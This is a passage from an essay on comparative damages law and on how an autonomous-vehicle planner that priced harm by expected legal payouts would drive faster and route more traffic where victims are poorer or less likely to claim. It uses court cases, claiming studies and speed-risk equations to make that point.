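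Disability raises the same problem as ethnicity, because disabled people earn less on average. A construction vehicle killed an eleven-year-old deaf girl in Osaka in 2018. The district court set her lost earnings at 85% of the average for all workers. In January 2025 the Osaka High Court raised them to the full average.

### Notional incomes, caps and fixed sums

Indian courts and tribunals assign a notional income to victims who had no pay. In *Kirti v. Oriental Insurance* (2021) the Supreme Court endorsed notional incomes for homemakers, partly to recognise the value of their work. The figures for children were very low for a long time. In 2013 the court used 30,000 rupees a year for a ten-year-old boy, but in 2025 it told tribunals to use the state's minimum wage for skilled workers. A notional income means that the injurer bears some economic cost for a child's death, although a well-paid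 adult's death still costs far more.

The Chinese formula for deaths goes further and leaves out the victim's own pay. The main payment is the same for a banker and an unemployed person of the same age who die in the same city. Even without the old split between urban and rural victims, the payment still varies with local average income and the victim's age. The formula usually counts twenty years of income, but it counts fewer for victims over sixty and only five from the age of 75.

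The United States tried a compromise after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress set up a fund that offered families a quicker alternative to suing, and the Justice Department appointed the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg to run it. He published tables of presumed awards so that families could see roughly what they would receive before giving up the right to sue. The Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* reported that the formula took account of age, potential lost income and private insurance.

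Feinberg narrowed the differences between awards in several ways. FindLaw's *Ken Feinberg's 9/11 Victims Fund Rules Versus Cantor Fitzgerald's Critique* explains that the tables treated anyone who earned more than 98% of Americans as if they earned exactly that much. The rule reprinted by the online law library Chan Robles allowed him to assume that a child would have earned the average of all American wage earners. As Weinstein noted in *McMillan*, Feinberg also used men's working-life figures for every victim. This removed race from the calculation and gave women the longer working life of men.

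Awards still ranged from a guaranteed minimum of $250,000 to more than $8 million, according to JURIST's *9/11 victim compensation report released; shows success, inequities* (2004). The fund paid for 2,880 deaths, and JURIST's *Final report on 9/11 victim compensation* (2004) gives an average of over $2 million for each. Feinberg said afterwards that paying every claimant the same amount might have been better.

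### The rules side by side

An operator with vehicles in several countries would face all of these rules. If its planner used expected payouts as harm prices, the ranking of victims could change when a vehicle crossed a border. A low-wage worker's death would cost much less than a high earner's in California, but about the same in a Chinese city. The table compares how the systems calculate economic losses. The September 11 fund is closed, but it shows how a legislature might limit the effect of income on awards without eliminating it.

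| System | Differences removed or reduced | Differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| American states without a reform | None by statute, though individual judges may reject split tables | Race, sex, income, age, family background |
| Oregon | Race and ethnicity in lost earnings | Sex, income, age, family background |
| California and New Jersey | Reductions in lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or sex | Income, age, family background |
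| September 11 fund | Race and sex in working life; income above the 98th percentile | Income below that level, age, private insurance |
| England | Race; part of the gender pay gap; since 2026, the bar on young children's claims for lost years | Sex in the Ogden Tables, income, age, family background |
| France and Italy | Race; sex in wage figures | Sex in life expectancy, income, age, family background |
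| Israel | Ethnicity and sex in the statistics; family background for children; pay above three times the national average | Income up to that cap, age, gaps in judges' own predictions |
| Japan, after the Osaka ruling | The reduction for a child's deafness | Adults' income, age |
| India | The absence of any income for children and homemakers | Earners' income, age |
| China, main payment for a death | The victim's own income; urban or rural registration | Local average income, age above sixty |

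## From damages owed to money actually paid

The awards calculated so far are what a court would order if the victim sued and won in full. But many injured people never claim, and most of those who do claim accept a settlement. An operator that wanted to minimise its payments would therefore base its harm prices on the average amount it really pays after each kind of injury. In the planner's cost formula, D stood for what injuring a person would cost the operator. One way to break it down is:

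D = C × (F × A × S + K) + R

- C is the chance that the victim or the family brings a claim.
- F is the chance that the operator is liable.
- A is the damages a court would award at full liability, after any statutory cap.
- S is the share of A that remains after a settlement discount and any reduction for the victim's own fault.
- K is the operator's legal costs for each claim.
- R is the cost of bad publicity, which the operator may bear even if nobody claims.

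The expected payout is D multiplied by the probability of the injury. No court rules on liability in a settlement, but both sides bargain based on what a court would probably do, so F still affects the amount.

Differences in these factors multiply. If one victim would receive half the damages of another and is half as likely to claim, the operator can expect to pay the first a quarter as much, excluding legal and publicity costs.

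### Who brings a claim

*Accidental Injury Compensation in the United States* (Hensler, Marquis and colleagues, 1991) reports that only 19% of Americans injured in accidents considered a liability claim, although people injured in road accidents used the courts and insurers more than others did. The most detailed evidence on who claims comes from medical malpractice, because researchers can search hospital records for injuries that never led to a claim.

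Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, reviewed 14,700 hospital records from 1992 and found 161 injuries caused by negligence, 97% of which led to no claim. They then compared 109 of these non-claimants in Colorado with 256 people who had claimed. The odds of not claiming were 7.0 times as high for patients aged 75 or over as for those aged 18 to 44, and 3.6 times as high for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, as for the privately insured. Low income by itself doubled the odds, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 4.2, so there may be no effect. An earlier New York study with only 51 claimants, *Do the poor sue more?* (1993), found that poor patients' odds of claiming were about a fifth of other patients' odds, after allowing for the severity of the injury.

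The age gap may since have narrowed. Paik, Black and colleagues (2010), in *How Do the Elderly Fare in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, counted large paid claims in Texas for each day patients spent in hospital. In 1988 the rate for people aged 65 and over was about 20% of the rate for younger adults, and by about 2004 it had risen to 50%.

The evidence on income is mixed. Helland and Klerman (2024), in *Contingent Fees and Access to Justice*, used reports that New York City lawyers must file when they close an injury case, even if the client receives nothing. Between 2003 and 2013, people in poorer areas made more claims. Each additional $10,000 in an area's median income was associated with 0.335 fewer claims per 1,000 residents, compared with an average of 3.55. For recoveries above $100,000, the difference nearly disappeared, falling to about 2% for each $10,000.

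These rates are per resident, but a planner would need rates per injury. Poorer people are injured more often, so equal claims per resident could mean fewer claims per injury. But counting only large recoveries would miss some poor claimants, because a poor victim loses less in earnings and so is less likely to recover $100,000 for the same injury. The New York figures therefore do not show whether a poor victim of a given injury is less likely to claim.

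Evidence from road crashes gives an operator even less reason to expect that poor victims won't claim. Murgatroyd, Harris and colleagues (2017), in *Predictors of seeking financial compensation following motor vehicle trauma*, followed people who broke bones in crashes in New South Wales. Of those who said they were not at fault, 82% claimed within six months. People from better-off areas were less likely to claim than people from average ones, but the difference was not statistically significant among those eligible. *Injury liability and the decision to file a medical malpractice claim* found no effect of family income in malpractice cases involving children. The evidence for a lower C is stronger for old people than for poor people, and it comes mostly from hospitals.

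### Which cases lawyers accept

Most American injury lawyers work for a contingency fee, a share of whatever the client recovers. Hyman, Black and Silver (2015), in *The Economics of Plaintiff-Side Personal Injury Practice*, found that one third was the most common share. The lawyer usually pays the costs of the case in advance and loses that money if the client loses. With a one-third fee and $100,000 of costs, a lawyer breaks even at damages of $600,000 if the chance of winning is 50%, and at $750,000 if it is 40%. In the earlier table of six victims, the low-wage worker's death was worth $760,000 and the homemaker's $710,000, so a lawyer who expected a 40% chance of winning would take the worker's case and refuse the homemaker's. The operator would then pay the homemaker's family little or nothing, even though the damages owed differ by only $50,000.

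Malpractice lawyers do select cases in this way. For *Uncovering the Silent Victims of the American Medical Liability System*, Shepherd (2014) surveyed malpractice lawyers across the United States. Over 75% said they rejected more than 90% of the cases they screened, mainly because of low damages and high costs. Most wanted expected damages of at least $500,000 to take a case they were less certain of winning.

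An ordinary car crash costs much less to litigate, which may be why so many of the Australian victims claimed. But a claim about a self-driving car may be more like a malpractice case. Marchant and Bazzi (2020) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that the victim's lawyer would usually have to hire expensive experts who understand the system. That would make small claims less attractive, unless operators settle them quickly.

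### What remains after fault and settlement

A victim's own carelessness reduces the payment. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) explain in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* that in Minnesota, Ohio and Texas, a pedestrian who is 40% to blame loses 40% of the damages, and one who is more than half to blame receives nothing. Many courts treat very young children as incapable of negligence, which makes their claims harder to reduce. Poorer victims may lose more if they live beside roads with few crossings, where people more often cross illegally.

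There is less evidence on how settlement discounts vary. Someone who urgently needs money has a reason to accept a low offer, but this reason alone does not show how much less poor victims accept. In Texas, Paik and colleagues found that elderly claimants settled faster than younger adults and went to trial less often. Faster settlements and fewer trials may reduce the operator's legal costs as well as the amount it pays the victim.

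Many insurers use software to decide what to offer. With Colossus, the best-known program, a claims handler enters the injuries, the treatment and any lasting impairment. The program assigns severity points and converts the total into a recommended range for non-economic damages, using a scale that the insurer has adjusted to past settlements in the area. The handler adds lost wages separately. Since the points depend on the injury, not pay, this part of the offer should vary less with income. It can still vary with where the victim lives and how often they saw a doctor, because fewer visits mean less treatment to enter. In 2010 the insurer Allstate agreed to pay $10 million after state regulators examined how it adjusted the program, although the regulators did not find systematic underpayment.

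An operator could estimate S from its own past settlements, but these estimates go out of date. The Insurance Research Council's *Auto Injury Insurance Claims* reports that the average American payment for injuries to other people rose 7.8% a year, twice as fast as the price of medical care.

### How caps widen the gap

A cap on non-economic damages removes a larger share of the award when the person's economic losses are small. Suppose two people would each receive $1 million for pain and suffering, and one would also receive $3 million for lost earnings. A $250,000 cap reduces the higher award by 19% and the lower one by 75%. Shepherd cites studies finding that these caps reduce compensation most for women, children, old people and the poor, because non-economic damages make up a larger share of their awards.

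Caps also affect which cases lawyers accept. In Shepherd's example, a client expects $50,000 in economic damages and $500,000 in non-economic damages. A $250,000 cap reduces the lawyer's 33% fee from $181,500 to $99,000. Researchers asked sixty Texas lawyers about three imaginary clients with disfigured faces, once before Texas introduced a cap of this size for malpractice and once after. The lawyers became less willing to take each of the three clients, and their willingness fell most for the clients with low economic losses.

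The cap's effect on actual payments in Texas is less clear. A simulation had predicted that the cap would reduce total payouts in settled cases by 31% for elderly claimants and 16% for younger adults. Payouts to younger adults then fell from about $160 million a year to $48 million in 2007, in 1988 dollars, but the elderly share of all payouts stayed at around 15%. Paik and colleagues warn that an earlier rise in elderly claims may have hidden a larger effect on elderly claimants, and that many claims closed in those years still came under the old rules.

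By 2011, thirty states had caps on non-economic damages for malpractice. Fewer states cap them for road accidents, but Maryland's cap, for example, covers most injury and death claims.

The following example uses invented figures to show how these factors can combine. Two people die in similar accidents. A court would award $2.4 million in economic damages for the first and $0.4 million for the second, plus $0.6 million in non-economic damages for each. The first family has an 80% chance of claiming and the second 50%. In both cases, the operator has a 70% chance of being liable, settlement and fault reduce the damages to 80% of their full value, and a claim costs the operator $100,000 in legal fees. The difference in claim rates is larger than the road evidence supports for income alone.

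| Step | First death | Second death | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Damages before any cap | $3.00m | $1.00m | 3.0 |
| After a $250,000 cap on non-economic damages | $2.65m | $0.65m | 4.1 |
| After the chance of a claim | $2.12m | $0.33m | 6.5 |
| After liability, settlement and fault | $1.19m | $0.18m | 6.5 |
| With legal costs | $1.27m | $0.23m | 5.5 |

The threefold gap in damages has grown to a 5.5-fold gap in what the operator expects to pay. Capping total damages would narrow the gap. Ten states capped total damages for malpractice, often at $500,000 or $1 million, and a $1 million cap would make the two awards in the example equal.

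### Juries and companies that price lives

Evidence that a company weighed lives against money can persuade American jurors that it recklessly disregarded safety and should pay punitive damages. In 1999 a jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.9 billion, including $4.8 billion in punitive damages, to people burned when a speeding drunk driver hit their car from behind. GM had rejected a safer fuel tank that would have cost $8.59 more per vehicle. The jurors saw a 1973 memo in which a young engineer weighed the cost of preventing such fires against the deaths. Marchant and Bazzi note that there is no evidence GM ever used the memo. The judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

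Marchant and Bazzi also describe experiments in which mock jurors were more likely to award punitive damages, and awarded more, when a company had carried out a cost-benefit analysis. Awards were higher when the company used a proper, higher value for a life than when it counted only the compensation it would owe. So raising every harm price might make roads safer without making the operator look any better in court.

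The best-known case of this kind concerned the Ford Pinto. In 1972 another car hit a stalled Pinto from behind on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and the fire severely burned her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw. A jury awarded him about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the result in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981).

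In 1973, Ford sent federal regulators a memo opposing a proposed standard for fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. The memo covered 12.5 million cars and light trucks from all manufacturers, and did not deal with rear-end collisions or the Pinto in particular. It compared costs of $137 million with benefits of $49.5 million, counting each death at $200,000. That figure came from the regulators' own estimate of what a death costs society, mostly in lost output, and was not a forecast of damages. People often misdescribe the memo as Ford's calculation that paying burned Pinto owners would be cheaper than spending $11 on each car, and say that the jury punished Ford for it, but the judge did not let the jury see it. The jurors did see other evidence that Ford knew of cheap improvements to the fuel system and had considered how much it would save by delaying some of them.

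A planner that used expected payouts as harm prices would do what people wrongly believe the Pinto memo did, and it would also put a lower price on harming some people than others. Its operator could not easily argue, as GM could, that nobody had used the figures.

### Harsher judges and bad publicity

Self-driving cars may also face stricter judgment than human drivers. Rachlinski and Wistrich gave 967 trial judges short descriptions of an accident in which a taxi injured a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building misled either the driver or the self-driving taxi's sensors. In one version, the pedestrian had been jaywalking and looking at her phone. The judges put 52% of the fault on the self-driving taxi but 43% on the human-driven one. She would have recovered something from 67% of the judges when the taxi was self-driving and from 51% when a human drove it. In another version,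 the taxi company had admitted liability, and the judges only set damages for pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 for the accident with the self-driving taxi and $256,000 for the one with the human driver. A few very large awards raised both averages, and the median was $100,000 in each case.

This strictness would equalise harm prices less than one might expect. If F rises by the same proportion for every victim, the ratio between victims' damages-based payouts stays the same and the dollar gap grows. Higher awards for pain and suffering narrow the ratio, unless a cap cancels the increase.

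Publicity costs are probably a stronger equaliser, since newspapers can report a crash without knowing what the victim earned. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and the company settled with her relatives within two weeks. GM settled with a motorcyclist who had hit one of its self-driving cars in San Francisco, although the police had found him solely at fault. Marchant and Bazzi suggest that companies settle such cases quickly to avoid bad publicity or large punitive awards. A child's death might well attract more attention than an adult's, which would raise R when lost-earnings damages may be zero.

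### When punitive damages nearly close the gap

Suppose each of the two deaths in the table also carries a 1% chance that a jury learns how the operator priced its victims and awards $1 billion in punitive damages. This adds $10 million to the expected payout for each. The operator now expects to pay $11.27 million for the first death and $10.23 million for the second, so the first costs only about 10% more.

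The result depends on the punitive award being the same for both victims. Shepherd notes that states that cap punitive damages for malpractice typically set the limit at a fixed sum or three times the compensatory award, whichever is greater. With a limit of three times the compensatory award, the same 1% chance adds about $80,000 for the first death and $20,000 for the second, and the first still costs 5.4 times as much. The example also assumes that both families are equally likely to bring the case that exposes the prices. That may be reasonable, since a possible large punitive award would give lawyers a reason to accept a client whose losses were small.

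An operator could avoid most of this risk by pricing victims equally. If it instead added $10 million to each unequal price, the first death would still cost $1.04 million more than the second. A planner that had to expose one of the two people to the same risk would still expose the second.

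## What a payout-minimising planner does with unequal prices

If a planner used expected payouts as harm prices, its speed on each street and its route for each trip would depend on who might be nearby. This logic predates self-driving cars and applies to any injurer who wants to keep costs down and knows roughly who might get hurt.

### Two neighbourhoods and one standard of care

Porat imagines a driver, John, who hits a pedestrian at 30 mph in a rich neighbourhood and, a day later, hits another at the same speed in a poor one. Driving conditions are the same, and he would have avoided both accidents by driving slightly slower. Courts apply the same standard of care in both places, and Porat found no decision suggesting otherwise. But the first accident will usually cost John more in damages. Porat calls this a misalignment, because courts value the two victims equally when they decide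 how careful John should have been but not when they decide what he owes.

Suppose the expected harm, measured by court awards, is 15 in the rich neighbourhood and 5 in the poor one. Courts use the average to set a single standard, so John must take precautions costing up to 10.

In the rich neighbourhood, he can spend 10 on precautions and owe nothing, or spend nothing and expect to pay 15 in damages. He spends 10 and no more, because that frees him from liability. In the poor neighbourhood, spending 10 would also free him from liability, but he expects to pay only 5 in damages if he spends nothing, so he would rather risk liability. If the only available precaution costs more than 5, he takes none. Usually he can slow down by 1 mph at a time, and he will do so as long as each step saves more in expected damages than the lost time is worth. He will still never spend more than 5 in total.

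Uncertainty about how a court will rule can widen the difference. A driver who fears being found careless even if he spends 10 has a reason to spend a little more in the rich neighbourhood. In the poor neighbourhood he can still lose at most 5, so the same fear typically does not make him spend more than that.

In this example, the single standard does not increase the care John takes towards poor victims. He would take the same care if courts required only 5 in the poor neighbourhood. The standard changes only his spending on care for the rich, which is 10 instead of 15. Scholars disagree about whether unequal care could ever be justified, but earnings-based damages encourage it either way.

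### Who gets the safer bus

Avraham, who published a later version of *Torts and Discrimination* with Kimberly Yuracko in 2017, applies the same reasoning to how a company allocates its precautions. In the example, a manager runs school buses for boys' schools and girls' schools in white and Black neighbourhoods. Some buses are safer than others, and some drivers are better. When the manager asks for a way to cut accident costs, the staff propose sending the best drivers and buses to the white boys and the worst to the Black girls. The company could then pay less for the same number of accidents.

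In Avraham's example, a white boy and a Black girl each have a 0.3% chance of losing a leg with an ordinary driver and a 0.2% chance with a better one. The loss would be $2 million for the boy and $1.5 million for the girl, because the statistics predict lower earnings for her. Avraham uses these figures to work out what each family would pay for a better driver, but a company that expected to pay for the losses could use them too. If it had only one better driver, assigning that driver to the boy would save $2,000 in expected damages, compared with $1,500 for the girl. The expected number of injuries is the same either way, so the company only decides which child bears the greater risk.

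The outcome is worse when the company can buy more safety. If a better driver costs an extra $1,800 per child, the company hires one for the boy and not for the girl. If the loss were $2 million for either child, it would hire a better driver for each.

These decisions concern the care level, meaning how carefully a company does something. Damages can also affect the activity level, meaning how much of it the company does, or where. Avraham's example is the delivery company FedEx, which had more than 30,000 vehicles on the road and about three accidents a day. If accidents cost FedEx less in Black neighbourhoods, it has a reason to take more care in white ones by driving more slowly. Because driving slowly takes time, it also has a reason to shift its activity by sending more trucks through Black neighbourhoods, where it can drive faster. A factory owner faces the same two decisions when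 choosing whether to install equipment that reduces pollution and where to build.

None of these examples requires anyone to be prejudiced. The bus company's manager is uncomfortable with the plan, but the legal department replies that rejecting it might breach the manager's duty to the company.

The rerouting example depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, a company that met the standard of care everywhere would owe nothing on either route if courts made no mistakes. It would gain from choosing the route with lower damages only if it expected to be liable for some accidents, for instance because courts sometimes err or because it had decided to drive carelessly there. Under strict liability, it pays for accidents on both routes, so it always has a reason to compare them.

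### The speed a planner would choose

Strict liability also makes the planner's calculation simplest. Suppose the planner has to choose one speed for a street, and counts only time and injuries:

cost of a trip = T/v + k × v³ × D

- v is the speed in miles per hour.
- T is the cost of an hour multiplied by the length of the street in miles, so T/v is what the trip costs in time.
- k is a number that describes how dangerous the street is, so k × v³ is the probability of injuring someone on one trip. The exponent of 3 is an assumption.
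- D is the harm price.

Driving faster reduces the first term and increases the second. The cheapest speed is the one at which a slightly higher speed would save exactly as much in time as it added to the expected payout. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives

T/v² = 3 × k × v² × D, and therefore v = [T / (3kD)]^(1/4).

The planner's speed is therefore proportional to D^(−1/4). The risk of injury is proportional to the cube of the speed, and so to D^(−3/4). If two streets are identical except that one has a third of the other's harm price, the planner drives 3^(1/4) = 1.32 times as fast on the lower-priced street and is 3^(3/4) = 2.28 times as likely to injure someone there.

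In a dollar example, two one-mile streets have harm prices of $3 million and $1 million, the same ratio as Porat's 15 and 5. An hour of the vehicle's time costs $18, and at 20 mph the vehicle injures someone once in 10 million trips. The middle row of the table shows the result if the planner used the average price, $2 million, on both streets.

| Harm price | Speed chosen | Cost of time per trip | Expected payout per trip | Injuries per 10 million trips |
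|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $3m | 20.0 mph | $0.90 | $0.30 | 1.00 |
| $2m | 22.1 mph | $0.81 | $0.27 | 1.36 |
| $1m | 26.3 mph | $0.68 | $0.23 | 2.28 |

The operator injures more than twice as many people on the cheaper street but pays 24% less in damages there. An operator that judged safety by its claims bill would conclude that the cheaper street had a good safety record.

Unequal prices also increase the total number of injuries. With 10 million trips on each street, prices of $3 million and $1 million lead to 3.28 injuries, 21% more than the 2.71 at a price of $2 million on both. The increase is the same for prices of 15 and 5 compared with 10 on both. Total injuries rise because a price cut increases risk more than an equal price rise reduces it. Raising the price from $2 million to $3 million prevents 0.36 injuries, while lowering it from $2 million to $1 million causes 0.92.

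The effect grows with the price gap. With the 5.5-fold gap in the earlier example of two deaths, the planner would drive 53% faster on the street with the lower harm price, and the risk there would be 3.6 times as high. If the harm price is zero, as for the retired person's death in the earlier table, the equation has no cheapest speed, so only some other cost or rule would stop the planner from going faster.

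### How much depends on the cube

The exponent comes from the Power Model, a rule of thumb in which accidents increase with a power of the traffic's speed. Nilsson, who developed the model, proposed an exponent of 2 for all injury accidents, 3 for fatal and serious ones and 4 for fatal ones, as Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019) explain in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*. *Drivers’ behavior confronting fixed and point-to-point speed enforcement camera*, a simulation study, also assumes an exponent of 3 for fatal and serious injuries.

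The true figure could be higher or lower. Elvik and colleagues combined studies of changes in speed limits or enforcement, using data at least partly from after 2000, and estimated exponents of about 4 for injury accidents and between 5.5 and 6.7 for the number of people killed. Elvik (2009), in *The Power Model of the relationship between speed and road safety*, analysed 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that speed matters less in urban areas than in rural ones, which suggests a lower figure.

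The planner's behaviour is less sensitive to the exponent than one might expect. With an exponent of n, its speed is proportional to D^(−1/(n+1)) and its risk to D^(−n/(n+1)). The following figures are for a threefold price gap:

| Exponent | Extra speed on the cheaper street | Risk compared with the dearer street | Extra injuries compared with one average price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 44% | 2.1 times | 18% |
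| 3 | 32% | 2.3 times | 21% |
| 4 | 25% | 2.4 times | 23% |
| 6 | 17% | 2.6 times | 26% |

A higher exponent brings the two speeds closer together but pushes the risks further apart. Comparing only the speeds could therefore understate the difference in danger, especially for fatal accidents.

An exponential model, in which each additional kilometre per hour multiplies the number of accidents by the same factor, fits the evidence about equally well. Elvik and colleagues estimated a coefficient of slightly more than 0.06 for injury accidents, which means about 6% more accidents for each additional kilometre per hour. Under this model, a planner that drove at 20 mph on the street with higher damages would choose about 26 mph on the street with lower damages, where the risk would be 1.8 times as high. The speed difference depends on which curve is used, but under both the planner drives faster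 where damages are lower.

All of these estimates come from traffic with human drivers. An automated vehicle that brakes sooner might have a different curve, so the figures in the tables are not forecasts. Elvik and colleagues found the same relationship for individual drivers as for the average speed of traffic, which makes the estimates somewhat more applicable to a planner that controls the speed of only one vehicle.

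The equation also assumes that D does not change with speed, although faster collisions are more likely to kill. In the earlier table of six victims, the payout for the low-wage worker was $0.76 million for death and $4.65 million for permanent disability. Suppose that a collision at one speed kills a fifth of such victims and disables the rest, and that a collision at a higher speed kills half. The average payout per collision falls from $3.9 million to $2.7 million. The vehicle would probably have more collisions at the higher speed, so its total payouts might still rise. But a planner that predicted the type of injury as well as the victim would save less by slowing down than the table suggests, and in some cases would save nothing.

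### Choosing a route

Suppose a vehicle can reach the same place by two routes that take equally long. It injures one person per million trips on the first route, at a harm price of $3 million per injury, so the expected payout is $3 a trip. It injures two people per million trips on the second, at a harm price of $1 million per injury, so the expected payout is $2 a trip. The planner takes the second route. Over a million trips, the operator saves $1 million and its vehicles injure one more person.

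The planner would even take a longer route to do this. If the vehicle's time costs $18 an hour, the planner would accept a detour of up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds to save $1. If everyone had the same harm price, whatever it was, the first route would be cheaper and the planner would take it.

A small change in the harm price changes the planner's speed only slightly, but it can switch the planner's choice of route. In this example, the two routes cost the same when the price on the second is $1.5 million. At $1.4 million the planner sends every trip down the second route, and at $1.6 million it sends none. Human drivers who disagreed about the best route would use both. A fleet running the same planner with the same prices would switch together, so a small change to one price estimate could move a lot of traffic into a neighbourhood. Congestion would limit this, because the second route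 would lose its advantage once the extra traffic delayed each trip by more than 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

The changes in speed and route can also reinforce each other. A planner that routes vehicles through a neighbourhood because payouts are lower there will also drive them faster there, as Avraham expects of the delivery trucks. Residents then face more vehicles, each moving faster.

### What would shrink the difference

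A low enough speed limit removes the difference in speed. With a limit of 20 mph, the planner in the first table would drive at 20 on both streets. With a limit of 25, it would drive at 20 on one street and 25 on the street with the lower harm price, where the risk would still be nearly twice as high. Elvik concluded that roads need speed limits because drivers who choose freely are unlikely to choose the speed that is best for society. A planner that counts only its operator's costs is also unlikely to choose that speed.

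Avraham warns against relying on a uniform speed limit. Such a limit only sets a maximum, so a company's vehicles can still drive more slowly where accidents are expensive. It also does not restrict the choice of route or how much room a vehicle leaves when passing a cyclist.

In the equation, a higher cost of delay, T, increases both speeds in the same proportion, so the ratio between them does not change. But if time cost about $44 an hour instead of $18, the calculated speed would reach 25 mph even on the street with the higher harm price, so the planner would drive at the same speed on both streets under a 25 mph limit. Heavy traffic has a similar effect, since a vehicle in a queue cannot go faster than the one in front.

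Under negligence, a standard of care could do more than a speed limit, depending on what an operator pays after breaching it. Suppose courts require vehicles to drive no faster than 22.1 mph on both streets, and an operator that complies owes nothing. On the cheaper street, complying costs $0.81 a trip in time. If the operator had to pay for every injury at 26.3 mph, driving at that speed would cost $0.91 a trip in time and damages, so the planner would comply. It would breach the standard only where the harm price was below about $630,000.

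But some of the injuries at 26.3 mph would also have happened at 22.1 mph. Porat assumes that courts make a negligent injurer pay only for harm that due care would have prevented. Driving at 26.3 mph then costs only $0.78, so the planner breaches the standard. Proving which injuries the extra speed caused would often be hard, so an operator might expect a result between these two.

The effect of unequal prices also depends a great deal on how well the planner can tell potential victims apart. Porat accepts that most injurers cannot know in advance whether they will hit someone with a high income. A planner in that position would have to use the average price everywhere. A planner that knows who tends to use each street could use a different average for each, but most streets are mixed, so the averages would differ less than the individual prices. Suppose people with harm prices of $3 million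 and $1 million use both streets, but the first group makes up 60% of the people on one street and 40% on the other. The average prices are $2.2 million and $1.8 million. The planner would drive 5% faster on the street with the lower average and create 16% more risk there.

Costs that are the same for every victim also dilute the difference. A vehicle probably has many minor crashes for each one that injures somebody. If it has fifty, each causing $20,000 of damage, and these crashes also increase with the cube of speed, they add $1 million to the price on both streets, making the prices effectively $4 million and $2 million. The planner then drives 19% faster on the cheaper street instead of 32%, and the risk there is 1.7 times as high instead of 2.3 times. With the 1% chance of a $1 billion punitive award from the earlier example of two deaths, speeds would differ by only about 2% and risks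 by about 8%.

Finally, engineers can limit risk with a very large penalty above a threshold probability, as in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*. With a threshold of one injury in 10 million trips, the planner would drive at 20 mph on both streets, whatever the harm prices. A looser threshold of two injuries in 10 million would slow it only from 26.3 to 25.2 mph on the street with the lower harm price. A threshold removes the difference in speed only if it is strict enough to make the planner drive more slowly on both streets than the prices would.

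### Why a machine's precautions are less sticky

Porat doubts that human injurers often adjust their care in this way. He argues that it is unrealistic to expect drivers to change their precautions from street to street, even when they know that the typical victim changes. Doctors in a public hospital also could not easily vary their standard of treatment according to each patient's income. Porat describes precautions as sometimes "sticky". He thinks some injurers could adjust, including employers and polluters, who often know whom they are endangering and have time to plan.

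Drivers do not look up the incomes of local residents partly because they would save so little on a single trip. If a vehicle in the first table ignored the price difference and also drove at 26.3 mph on the street where harm costs more, each trip would cost the operator $1.37 instead of $1.20. By saving that 17 cents on each of 10 million such trips, an operator would save $1.7 million, and its planner would need only one more number for each street on its map.

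A planner already adjusts its speed to bends, junctions and parked cars, so adjusting it to harm prices as well would take no extra effort from anyone on the road. The operator would make the decision once, when it approved the objective, and every vehicle would then apply it on every street. The manager of the bus company had to look at a list of schools and decide which children would get the worse drivers, but someone who approves a formula might never see such a list.

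Some of a machine's precautions would still be hard to adjust from place to place. A vehicle has the same brakes and sensors wherever it goes, and its manufacturer cannot improve them for one street. An operator with vehicles of different ages could still send the older ones to the neighbourhood where damages are lower, as the bus company did. Engineers might also prefer a simpler planner with fewer inputs to test. Fixed equipment and simpler planners would mean less adjustment than the equation gives, but neither makes adjustment as impractical as it is for a human driver.

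### Small differences on every trip

Casey points out that choosing an ordinary driving speed raises a moral problem similar to choosing whom to hit in an emergency. Each small change in speed alters the risk to passengers and to people outside the vehicle, and a change that affects millions of people will injure some who would otherwise have been safe.

Suppose a fleet makes 100 million trips a year on each of the two kinds of street in the first table. With unequal prices, it injures about 10 people a year on the streets where harm has the higher price and 23 where it has the lower price. With the average price on both, it would injure between 13 and 14 on each. The price difference therefore causes about nine more injuries a year on the lower-price streets and prevents three or four on the higher-price streets. Yet it raises the risk of injury on any one trip along a lower-price street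 by less than one in 10 million. After an accident there, investigators would find that the vehicle was travelling at 26 mph, which might be well within the speed limit.

In an emergency, by contrast, even a tiny price gap can decide whom the planner hits. If it had to hit one of two people, with harm prices of $3 million and $2.9 million, and nothing else distinguished them, it would hit the one with the lower price every time. The same gap between two streets would change its speed by less than 1% and the risk by less than 3%. Small errors in the harm prices therefore do little damage in ordinary driving, where most of the damage comes from large gaps. A rule that only prohibited choosing between victims in an emergency would leave every speed in the first table unchanged.

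## Evidence that harm prices move risk, and what vehicle planners weigh today

The planner in the earlier examples drives faster where the price of harm is lower because its objective includes that price. People and companies may or may not respond to damages in the same way. If they do, unequal damages already expose some groups to more danger, and a planner would make that disparity follow damages more precisely. Otherwise, the planner would introduce a new disparity in danger.

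### Do accidents rise when damages fall?

Because researchers cannot assign damages to states at random, they have studied American states that changed their accident law at different times, mostly to reduce what injurers pay. If the price of harm determines how careful people are, these reductions should lead to more accidents.

Rubin and Shepherd (2007), in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, studied deaths from falls, poisoning, drowning, fires and other accidents outside road traffic between 1981 and 2000. They compared how death rates changed in states with and without each reform, allowing for differences in income, unemployment, age, alcohol consumption and hospital beds. The second column of figures comes from a check that also allowed each state its own long-run trend.

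| Reform | Change in death rate | With separate state trends |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cap on non-economic damages | −3.5% | −2.2% |
| Stronger evidence needed for punitive damages | −2.6% | +0.9% |
| Limits on product liability | −3.8% | +0.1% |
| Limits on interest for the time before judgment | −4.9% | −1.7% |
| Deducting what the victim's own insurance paid | +4.7% | +3.6% |
| Telling the jury what the victim's own insurance paid | +2.4% | −1.2% |

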